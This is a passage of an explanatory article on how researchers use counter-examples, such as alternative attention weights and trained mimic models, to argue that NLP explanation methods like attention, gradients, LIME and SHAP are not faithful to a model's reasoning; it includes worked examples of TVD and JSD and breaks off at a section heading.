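# Counter-example arguments against the faithfulness of model explanations in NLP

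## Faithfulness and the form of a disproof by counter-example

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for handling human language, an explanation of a model's decision is an account of why the model made it. Neural language models make decisions by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers (the model's weights), and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 of them in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. The explanations may be incorrect, and researchers who doubt a method often argue by counter-example. They produce two models that make the same decisions but get different explanations, or two that get the same explanation but make different decisions.

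A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive or negative. Suppose it labels the review "This movie is great. I love it.", an example from Lyu and colleagues, as positive, and an explanation method highlights "great" and "love". The highlighting is an attribution, an explanation that scores each word by its importance to the decision. Most readers will conclude that the classifier answered "positive" because of those two words, but this claim about its internal process could be false. If short reviews in the training data happened to be favourable, the classifier might be responding mainly to length.

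### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged NLP researchers to distinguish the two properties, because many papers had measured one and reported the other. For example, highlighting "great" and "love" to explain a sentiment classifier's prediction is plausible however the classifier works, because people would pick those words themselves.

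Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a faithful explanation and a convincing one with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked readers which words they would go by and gave them their own answer as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing, but it would have no connection with the model.

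Real explanations can also look absurd and still be informative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Their explanation method gave "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as grounds for one of the classifier's decisions. These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class, so relying on it could help a classifier considerably. An odd-looking explanation may mean that the model reasons oddly or that the explanation is wrong, and we can't tell which from how the explanation looks.

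Some measurements also support the distinction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored explanations of three language models' judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. One score measured how far the highlighted words overlapped with words that human annotators had marked, and the other measured how well the highlighted words preserved the model's decision compared with randomly chosen words. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation but is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

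An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their performance would improve, although the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its answers.

The distinction matters in practice when someone acts on the explanation as a statement of the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,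 point out that both the rules and their purpose require those reasons to be the real basis of the decision, and that developers have proposed using attribution methods to write these notices.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the highlighted words and see how much the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and see how much confidence remains (sufficiency). Shanklin and colleagues show that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Results also depend on the details of the procedure. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unhighlighted words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset crossed their threshold for evidence of faithfulness. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing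 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. A counter-example avoids part of this difficulty because it is meant to show that a method fails without measuring how faithful a given explanation is.

### What the explanation methods compute

Attention weights come from inside the model. A network with attention turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state. It scores each hidden state for relevance and converts the scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. It then computes its decision from the weighted average α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, where h₁, h₂, … are the hidden states and α₁, α₂, … are their weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies networks of this design. People who use the weights as an attribution read a large weight at "great" as a sign that "great" mattered. Strictly,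 the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which also carries information about the surrounding words.

An input gradient measures how fast the model's score for a class, such as "positive", would change if a word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it, changed very slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the absolute value of this derivative as the importance of each component of the embedding. This approximates the model with a linear function near the given text, and they found a case where the approximation was misleading. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high gradients only on the second clause. But it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the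 first clause, where the gradients were low.

Integrated gradients fix one weakness of plain gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 had x been 0. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, all-zero embeddings) to the actual input, then multiply the average by the distance between the two. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

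Perturbation methods change the text and measure the effect on the output, so they don't need access to the model's internals. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes words at random to make many versions of the text and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The formula has a coefficient for each of a limited number of words, and these coefficients are the explanation.

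SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages a word's contribution over all possible orders of adding the words. Suppose a classifier's probability for "positive" is 0.5 with no words known, 0.8 with "great" alone, 0.7 with "fun" alone and 0.9 with "great fun". "Great" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. "Fun" adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Most models cannot process a text with gaps, so SHAP handles an absent word by averaging the model's output over what might have been there. The two perturbation methods are closely related, since Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, under one particular weighting of the damaged texts.

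### The assumptions beneath tests of faithfulness

Researchers who cannot observe a model's reasoning have to infer it from something they can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and identified three assumptions behind them, which the researchers had often left unstated.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg draw two corollaries from it. According to Corollary 1.1, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They illustrate this with *Attention is not not Explanation*, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained a mimic model, a second network that reproduces the decisions of an ordinarily trained base model but yields different explanations. According to Corollary 1.2, an explanation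 from which decisions can be derived, such as a short list of rules meant to summarise a network, is unfaithful if those decisions differ from the model's.

The prediction assumption makes the same kind of link within a single model: the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. It implies Corollary 2, that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. If a classifier calls both "This movie is great" and "This film is great" positive with equal confidence, a faithful method should not attribute the prediction to "great" in one sentence and "This" in the other. Jacovi and Goldberg also require the converse, that explanations of dissimilar decisions be dissimilar.

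Tests that delete highlighted words rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that the parts contribute independently of one another.

The model assumption is an "if and only if" statement, so it combines two claims. The first is that models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning process, and the second is the converse. A critic can accept one claim and deny the other, and each of the two forms of counter-example depends on a different one.

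### The two forms of counter-example

Where two models decide alike and get different explanations, the argument runs as follows.

1. If two models make the same decisions, they use the same reasoning process.
2. If two models use the same reasoning process, a faithful method gives them the same explanation.
3. Models A and B make the same decisions, and the method gives them different explanations.
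4. Therefore the method is not faithful.

The argument does not show which explanation is faulty. If the highlighted word is "great" for A and "movie" for B, then at least one of the two attributions is wrong, but it may be only B's.

Two models can make "the same decisions" on one text, on a test set of several thousand, or on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues used the strictest of these readings when they defined implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal attributions. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. SHAP values also satisfy it, because they are computed from outputs alone. Attention weights may violate it because they are part of the network's internal computation. To get different gradients from two models that make the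 same decisions, a researcher must therefore use models whose outputs differ on some inputs, typically ones that the comparison of decisions leaves out.

Where the explanations agree and the decisions do not, the argument uses the other half of the model assumption.

1. If two models use the same reasoning process, they make the same decisions.
2. If a faithful method gives two models the same explanation, they use the same reasoning process.
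3. The method gives models A and B the same explanation, and they make different decisions.
4. Therefore the method is not faithful.

The usual way to obtain such a pair is to randomise the weights of one of the models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that randomises a trained network's weights all at once, progressively from layer to layer, or in a single layer at a time, and then compares the new explanation with the old one. The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should. By contrast, a method that highlighted every adjective would mark "great" in our review for both the trained classifier and the randomised one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the verdict that a method explains nothing about the model if randomising the weights leaves the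 method's output unchanged.

Both arguments carry over to the prediction assumption, with one model on two similar inputs in place of the two models.

A single pair can be enough to disprove that a method is faithful, because calling it faithful without qualification means claiming that its explanations are accurate for every model and every input. One failure makes that claim false, however many successes there are. No finite number of successes can prove it, since the next pair might fail. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a proof would require checking a very large number of cases, perhaps the entire input space.

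Even a complete check would not show that a method is faithful. Lyu and colleagues stress that tests of this kind examine necessary conditions for faithfulness, which an unfaithful method may also satisfy. The adjective highlighter, for example, gives every model the same explanation of a text. It therefore passes every test that checks whether models that decide alike get different explanations, even though its explanations carry no information about any model.

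A counter-example can disprove a claim of faithfulness only if it falls within the claim's scope. For example, a pair of medical classifiers cannot disprove a claim that attention weights are faithful for one kind of network on film reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They therefore prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property.

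In each argument, the experiment supplies only premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 come from the assumptions about reasoning and from a view of what faithfulness requires. A defender of the method can therefore accept the pair as genuine but reject premise 1 or 2, as Lyu and colleagues do when they deny that models with equal outputs must reason alike.

### Measuring how far decisions and explanations differ

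Trained models almost never produce exactly equal outputs, so in practice premise 3 depends on two distances. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance for the decisions and Jensen-Shannon divergence for the attention weights, as do Wiegreffe and Pinter.

A classifier's output is a probability for each label. The total variation distance (TVD) between two outputs p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences:

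TVD(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Suppose models A and B both read the review "a great film". A gives 0.95 to "positive" and 0.05 to "negative", and B gives 0.94 and 0.06. The TVD is ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. It would be 0 if the outputs were identical and 1 if the models were certain of opposite labels. With only two labels, TVD is the gap between the two probabilities for "positive".

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of attention weights, a and b, by way of their average m = (a + b)/2. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

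KL(a ‖ m) = a₁ ln(a₁/m₁) + a₂ ln(a₂/m₂) + …

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m)

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and it can be infinite. The JSD avoids both problems by taking each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two, then taking the mean of the results. Suppose A's weights on "a", "great" and "film" are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and B's are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. A's divergence from the average is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(1), or about −0.150 + 0.460 + 0 = 0.310. B's weights are A's with the first two swapped, so its divergence is also 0.310, and so is the JSD.

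JSD ranges from 0, when the two sets of weights are identical, to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), when no word has weight in both. If A had put all its weight on "great" and B had put all its weight on "a", the JSD would have reached that maximum.

Models A and B are a candidate for the first kind of disproof because their decisions are only 0.01 apart, while an attention display would highlight "great" for one and "a" for the other. Two models with a JSD near zero and a large TVD would be a candidate for the second kind. Neither formula sets a threshold at which "slightly different" becomes "different", so the experimenter has to choose one. A more lenient TVD threshold makes it easier to find models that count as making similar decisions, but it also weakens any disproof that depends on it.

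## Alternative attention weights inside one trained model

Jain and Wallace looked for counter-examples by running a trained classifier on a text, replacing its attention weights, and recomputing the output with the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. A heatmap of the original attention weights highlights the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output with these is still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either heatmap as the explanation.

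### The classifier and the correlation test

The classifier is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM) with an attention layer. A BiLSTM processes a text in both directions, so its hidden state at each word includes information from the words on both sides. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and an output layer converts the average into a prediction.

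Jain and Wallace trained such networks on seven datasets with two labels each. For sentiment, they used single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which average 19 words, and IMDB film reviews, which average 179. The other five were tweets that might mention an adverse drug reaction, newsgroup messages about hockey or baseball, business or world news, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. The task was to detect diabetes in one set of summaries and to tell chronic from acute anaemia in the other. They also tested question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

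Before changing any weights, "Attention is not Explanation" checked whether attention agreed with two other measures of a word's importance: the input gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the leave-one-out score, which is how much deleting the word changes the output. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.35 (0.36 for reviews classified as negative and 0.34 for those classified as positive). This means the rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with the half expected from unrelated rankings. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was just over 0.3. Across all the datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.11 on hockey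 messages to 0.50 on summaries of chronic anaemia.

The correlation between attention weights and gradients depended heavily on the encoder, the part of the network that produces the hidden states. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. In that network, the hidden state for "great" depends only on the word "great", so its attention weight applies to that word alone.

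These correlations are evidence against attention only if gradients and leave-one-out scores are themselves good guides to importance. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared five attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, and found that most of them disagreed with one another too. On IMDB, the τ between LIME and integrated gradients was only 0.105. Rejecting attention for low correlation would therefore mean rejecting nearly all of these methods as well. However, the methods agreed better on a BiLSTM, so this objection is weaker for the networks that Jain and Wallace studied.

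Kendall's τ may also exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review get almost no attention, so their order is largely noise. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) therefore used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB but 0.43 on Amazon reviews. The choice of measure therefore does not explain all of the disagreement.

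### Shuffling the weights

The two counterfactual tests compare attention with the classifier's own output, rather than with other explanations as the correlation does. In the first, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the network's attention weights among the words of a text, recomputed the output, and measured its total variation distance from the original output. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median distance.

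The median was 0.006 for the review with "waste". Many texts in the other datasets also had small medians, including texts where a single word held a large share of the attention. The heatmaps of these texts look most informative because they seem to trace the decision to one or two words.

Mohankumar and colleagues found a likely reason. If all the hidden states in a text are nearly the same, every weighted average of them is nearly the same too, so it hardly matters which word has which weight. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean, which is 1 when all of them point in the same direction. In ordinary trained LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

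They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, this cut conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights in the new networks changed the output substantially. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore depends on what the encoder has learned and is not inherent to attention.

### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle may miss the weights that would make the best counter-example. In their second test, Jain and Wallace searched for them directly:

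1. They fixed a tolerance for the output. For classification, the total variation distance from the original output could be at most 0.01. For question answering they allowed 0.05, because small changes across many possible answers add up.
2. They searched for several alternative sets of weights at once, maximising the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of each from the original weights and also from the other alternatives.
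3. They enforced the tolerance with a heavy penalty on any excess, and improved the weights step by step with a standard optimisation algorithm.
4. For each text, they recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

For many texts this JSD was close to the maximum of about 0.69, so the alternative weights fell on almost entirely different words. Jain and Wallace found that such alternatives tended to be harder to find when the original weights concentrated on one word, but the trend was weak, and every dataset contained texts with one dominant word and a very different alternative.

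A tolerance of 0.01 is less strict than it sounds when the classifier is confident. The classifier's output for the review with "waste" was 0.01, so any attention weights that gave an output between 0 and 0.02 would have counted as leaving the prediction unchanged.

Two sets of attention weights can also have a high JSD but give essentially the same explanation. In one question-answering example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in such examples the alternative weights fall on another occurrence of the correct answer word. JSD compares weights position by position, so moving all the weight from one "garden" to the other gives the maximum value, although both heatmaps highlight the same word.

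The diabetes dataset was the main exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only alternatives close to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words, such as "diabetic", are nearly enough to predict diabetes when they appear, and that the predicted probability drops if they lose their weight.

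### Why some predictions allow alternatives and others do not

A three-word text can reproduce both the general result and the exception. Suppose the words contribute scores of 2, 0 and 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these scores. The last step of Jain and Wallace's two-label classifiers works this way. The output layer multiplies the averaged hidden state by a fixed set of numbers, which gives the same result as turning each hidden state into a score and then averaging the scores. A fixed function then converts the average into a probability.

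With weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1. With weights of (0, 0, 1), it is also 1, so the prediction is the same. But no word has nonzero weight in both sets, so their JSD is the maximum, ln 2. One heatmap would highlight the first two words and the other only the third.

Any weights of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a), with a between 0 and 0.5, also give an average of 1. The three weights only have to sum to one and produce the right average, which leaves one of them free. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 177 weights are free, as long as none of the weights is negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly say that it is no surprise to find alternatives when a classifier combines 179 numbers into one.

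Now suppose that the original weights are (1, 0, 0). The average is 2, the highest score of any word, and moving any weight away from the first word lowers it. If the classifier uses the standard logistic function, an average of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.881. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps the probability above 0.871, which allows no more than about 9% of the weight to move. The largest possible JSD is then about 0.03.

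A discharge summary containing "diabetic" resembles this second case. That word has a much higher score than the rest and most of the weight, and the output stays high only if the word keeps that weight. A summary without such a word resembles the first case, or one that allows even more alternative weights. If all the words had the same score, any set of weights would give the same prediction.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different attention weights can produce the same output in a transformer if the text is long enough. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weighted averages. A head outputs a list of numbers rather than a single score, so alternative weights must meet more conditions. In BERT, the transformer they examined, each head works with 64 numbers. Reproducing them imposes at most 64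 conditions, and the weights must also sum to one, which adds another. With a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 128 − 65 = 63 weights therefore remain free.

The alternatives need not contain negative weights. Attention heads compute their weights with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every original weight is positive and stays positive after a small enough change in a free direction. Infinitely many sets of positive weights therefore give exactly the same head output and final prediction.

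The theorem guarantees that alternatives exist, but not that they differ much from the original weights. When nearly all the weight is on one token, as with (1, 0, 0), the differences may be tiny. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the component of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and called the remainder effective attention. Effective attention can contain negative numbers, so it is not a set of weights in the usual sense. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, which keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one and allows only one such set for each output.

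### Removing the highest weights

Researchers can also test attention without constructing a rival heatmap. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In the three-word example, zeroing the first weight in (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives (0, 1, 0), and the average falls from 1 to 0. Serrano and Smith used four datasets of reviews and questions, each with five or ten labels. Many of their networks computed their final attention weights over a document's sentences instead of its words.

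Some networks of this kind have recurrent encoders, which, like a BiLSTM, carry information along the whole text. In these networks, zeroing the highest weight changed the label for only about 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the final layer usually weighted ten or fewer sentences. Zeroing a randomly chosen weight changed the label much less often, so the highest weight did indicate importance to some extent. Redundancy probably explains part of why the label changed so rarely. A question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it, so removing one would not change the label even if the network was using it.

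To allow for redundancy, they removed weights one after another until the label changed. If attention ranks the hidden states well, removing the highest weights first should change the label after few removals. They compared this order with one based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Neither order necessarily finds the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the label, but the attention order often misses a smaller set that the gradient order finds.

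The number of removals needed to change a label also depended on the encoder. It was far lower in networks whose encoders combined each word only with its near neighbours than in those with recurrent encoders, and lower still in networks with no encoder. In networks with no encoder, attention generally ranked importance at least as well as gradients did. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed better with gradients when the encoder processed each word separately. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes related work by Tutek and Šnajder, who found that all the positions in a text had roughly the same influence on an LSTM's prediction.

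Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that are small and old by current standards. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a related test on language models that predict the next word. They raised the attention these models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on performance in GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, appeared to do some harm in a larger LLaMA model, and had mixed effects in a fourth model. These models are also small, and the LLaMA results come from two random seeds each, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

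### Whether overwritten weights make a second model

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative weights. Their main objection was that the weights are not independent of the rest of the network, because the attention layer computes them from the hidden states using parameters trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and inserted weights directly, without showing that any setting of the attention layer's parameters would produce them.

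Disproving faithfulness from equal decisions requires two models. Jain and Wallace had one model and a second set of attention weights that no trained model had produced. In the three-word example, the weights (0, 0, 1) give the right prediction, but an attention layer that has learned to score the first two words highly might never compute them.

The search was also much easier because it treated each text separately. It could move the weight to "was" in one review and to an unrelated word in the next, with no rule connecting the two choices. A real attention layer uses one set of parameters for all texts, so a rival layer would have to produce different weights but the same predictions across the whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, which makes it hard to judge how unusual a given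 JSD is.

Their remaining objection is philosophical, and they summarise it as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". They argue that attention weights offer one explanation of a prediction, not the only one, so finding another does not make the first false. If the network computed its output with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the third word added nothing to the average, even though weights of (0, 0, 1) would have given the same result.

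Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections, which first appeared as a blog post. In the final version, they concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they maintain that a model should then highlight all of them. They also limit their conclusions to the few types of attention they tested and to tasks such as classification, excluding tasks that output text, such as translation.

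How much of the original argument survives depends on how one reads the heatmap. If it is read as showing only that the network gave "waste" a high weight in its average, then it is correct and no alternative weights can refute it. But people usually also take it to mean that the classifier predicted "negative" because its attention was on "waste", and would have predicted something else had its attention been elsewhere. The alternative weights refute that stronger reading for the review in question, whether or not the attention layer could have produced them. They don't show that "waste" was unimportant, since the BiLSTM may have passed information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was". The exclusivity objection doesn't affect Serrano and Smith's results, which don't depend on a rival explanation.

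Wiegreffe and Pinter saw value in the counterfactual approach for studying how a network's inputs determine its outputs. They wrote that if one network could really produce many different sets of attention weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention would not reveal that relationship. They therefore set out to train complete networks that would predict like the original but attend to different words.

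## Mimic models trained to decide alike and attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each mimic as a complete network, with its own encoder, attention layer and output layer. A single set of parameters had to reproduce the base model's predictions with different attention across a whole dataset, whereas Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights for each text separately.

The base models and the mimics were BiLSTMs with an attention layer, and the texts came from six of the two-label datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. Wiegreffe and Pinter scored the networks by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It is the harmonic mean of the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right and the share of positive examples it finds.

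### The training loss

Training adjusts the mimic's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, while the base model stays fixed. For each text, the loss is

loss = TVD(mimic's prediction, base model's prediction) − λ × KL(mimic's attention ‖ base model's attention)

The first term penalises differences between the two models' predictions. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as the mimic's attention moves away from the base model's. λ (lambda) sets the trade-off between matching the predictions and differing in attention. The loss doesn't use the true labels, so the mimic learns to repeat the base model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

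The two models that read "a great film" in the earlier example can serve as the base model (A) and the mimic (B). Their predictions were 0.01 apart, and their attention weights were (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The KL divergence of B's weights from A's is 0.8 × ln 8 − 0.1 × ln 8, or about 1.46. If λ is 0.001, the loss is 0.01 − 0.00146, or about 0.0085. An exact copy of A would have a loss of 0, so training would favour the copy. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.01 − 0.0146 = −0.0046, so training would favour B.

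Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with KL divergence, which has no upper limit, but reported JSD. If a mimic puts nearly all its attention on a word that received only 0.0001 of the base model's, the KL divergence is about ln 10,000, or 9.2. Long texts contain many words with very small attention weights, which helps explain why values of λ near 0.001 were enough to shift the attention.

### Raising lambda on film reviews

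These are some of the results for IMDb film reviews, averaged over the test set:

| λ | F1 | TVD from base model | JSD from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

With λ at 0, the loss contains only the prediction term, and the mimic's predictions still differ from the base model's by 0.011 on average, so 0.011 is the baseline for later rows. The attention in this row is also close to the base model's, although nothing in the loss required it. The same happened on the other three datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this way, where the JSD at λ = 0 was between 0.056 and 0.098. A network trained to match these predictions tends to match the attention too, unless the second term in the loss pushes its attention away from the base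 model's.

Raising λ to just 0.0008 brings the JSD to 0.405, more than in the "a great film" example (0.310), while the TVD rises only from 0.011 to 0.014 and F1 does not change. At 0.001, the JSD is 0.615 and the TVD is double its starting value. At 0.005, the mimic attends to almost entirely different words, and F1 falls noticeably for the first time. The JSD was lower at a λ of 0.0005 than at 0.0004, so small differences between rows mean little.

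### Results on four datasets

Wiegreffe and Pinter tried between 10 and 16 values of λ on each of four datasets. From the mimics whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD above 0.4, they reported the one with the highest F1:

| Dataset | Base F1 | Mimic F1 | TVD at λ = 0 | TVD of chosen mimic | JSD of chosen mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
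| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

All four mimics classify about as well as their base models. Pushing the attention away added between 0.003 and 0.009 to the average TVD.

The predictions agree only approximately, and an average can hide large disagreements. An average TVD of 0.014 on IMDb could mean that every review's probability differs by 0.014, or that the models are certain of opposite labels on about 61 of the 4,356 test reviews and agree exactly on the rest. The figures also don't cover texts outside the test set. Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the mimics by their scores on the test texts, and for SST they also chose when to stop training that way, so the figures probably make the mimics look slightly better than they are.

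On the Diabetes dataset, the average TVD can stay low even when a mimic's predictions get worse. At λ = 0.001, the TVD is only 0.051, but F1 has dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. Only 319 of the 1,614 test summaries are of diabetic patients, so a mimic can misclassify many of them without raising the average much. Jain and Wallace had already found few alternative attention weights for this class.

### Reading the curves

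For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the mimics with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical axis. If attention is hard to manipulate, TVD rises steeply as soon as JSD does, and the curve is concave. If attention is easy to manipulate, TVD stays low until JSD is large, and the curve is convex. They took a fast early rise as support for using attention as a faithful explanation, and a slow rise as evidence against it.

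Most of the curves are convex. On IMDb, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 adds 0.003 to the TVD, the next 0.21 of JSD adds 0.008, and the last 0.076 adds 0.016. The SST curve is nearly flat. Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 leaves the JSD at about 0.62 and the TVD just under 0.04. The curve for the positive class of Diabetes is the closest to concave.

Part of the convexity comes from the measures themselves. JSD cannot exceed 0.693, but the loss keeps falling as KL divergence grows, so a large λ can keep damaging the predictions after the JSD has almost reached its maximum. On Anemia, the TVD rises from 0.074 to 0.086 while the JSD rises only from 0.690 to 0.693. Any such curve is likely to turn upward at its right-hand end. The TVD at a moderate JSD is a better guide, and it was small on all four datasets.

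Jain and Wallace's per-text search benefited from its extra freedom. The alternatives it found lie well below the curves, with attention that differs more and output that changes less. Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. Their example is a review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which every model rated positive with a probability above 0.998. The per-text search had moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while their trained mimic kept more than a tenth of the attention on each of several words.

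The size of the gap depends on how much TVD one allows. A mimic can reach a JSD of 0.691 on IMDb, almost the maximum, with a TVD of 0.038. The per-text search had a tolerance of 0.01, but it started from the base model's own hidden states, so it didn't have to learn to imitate the model. A trained mimic already has a TVD of 0.011 before training pushes its attention away from the base model's. Requiring one set of parameters for the whole dataset therefore raises the TVD needed for very different attention, but doesn't rule such attention out.

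### Does the task need attention?

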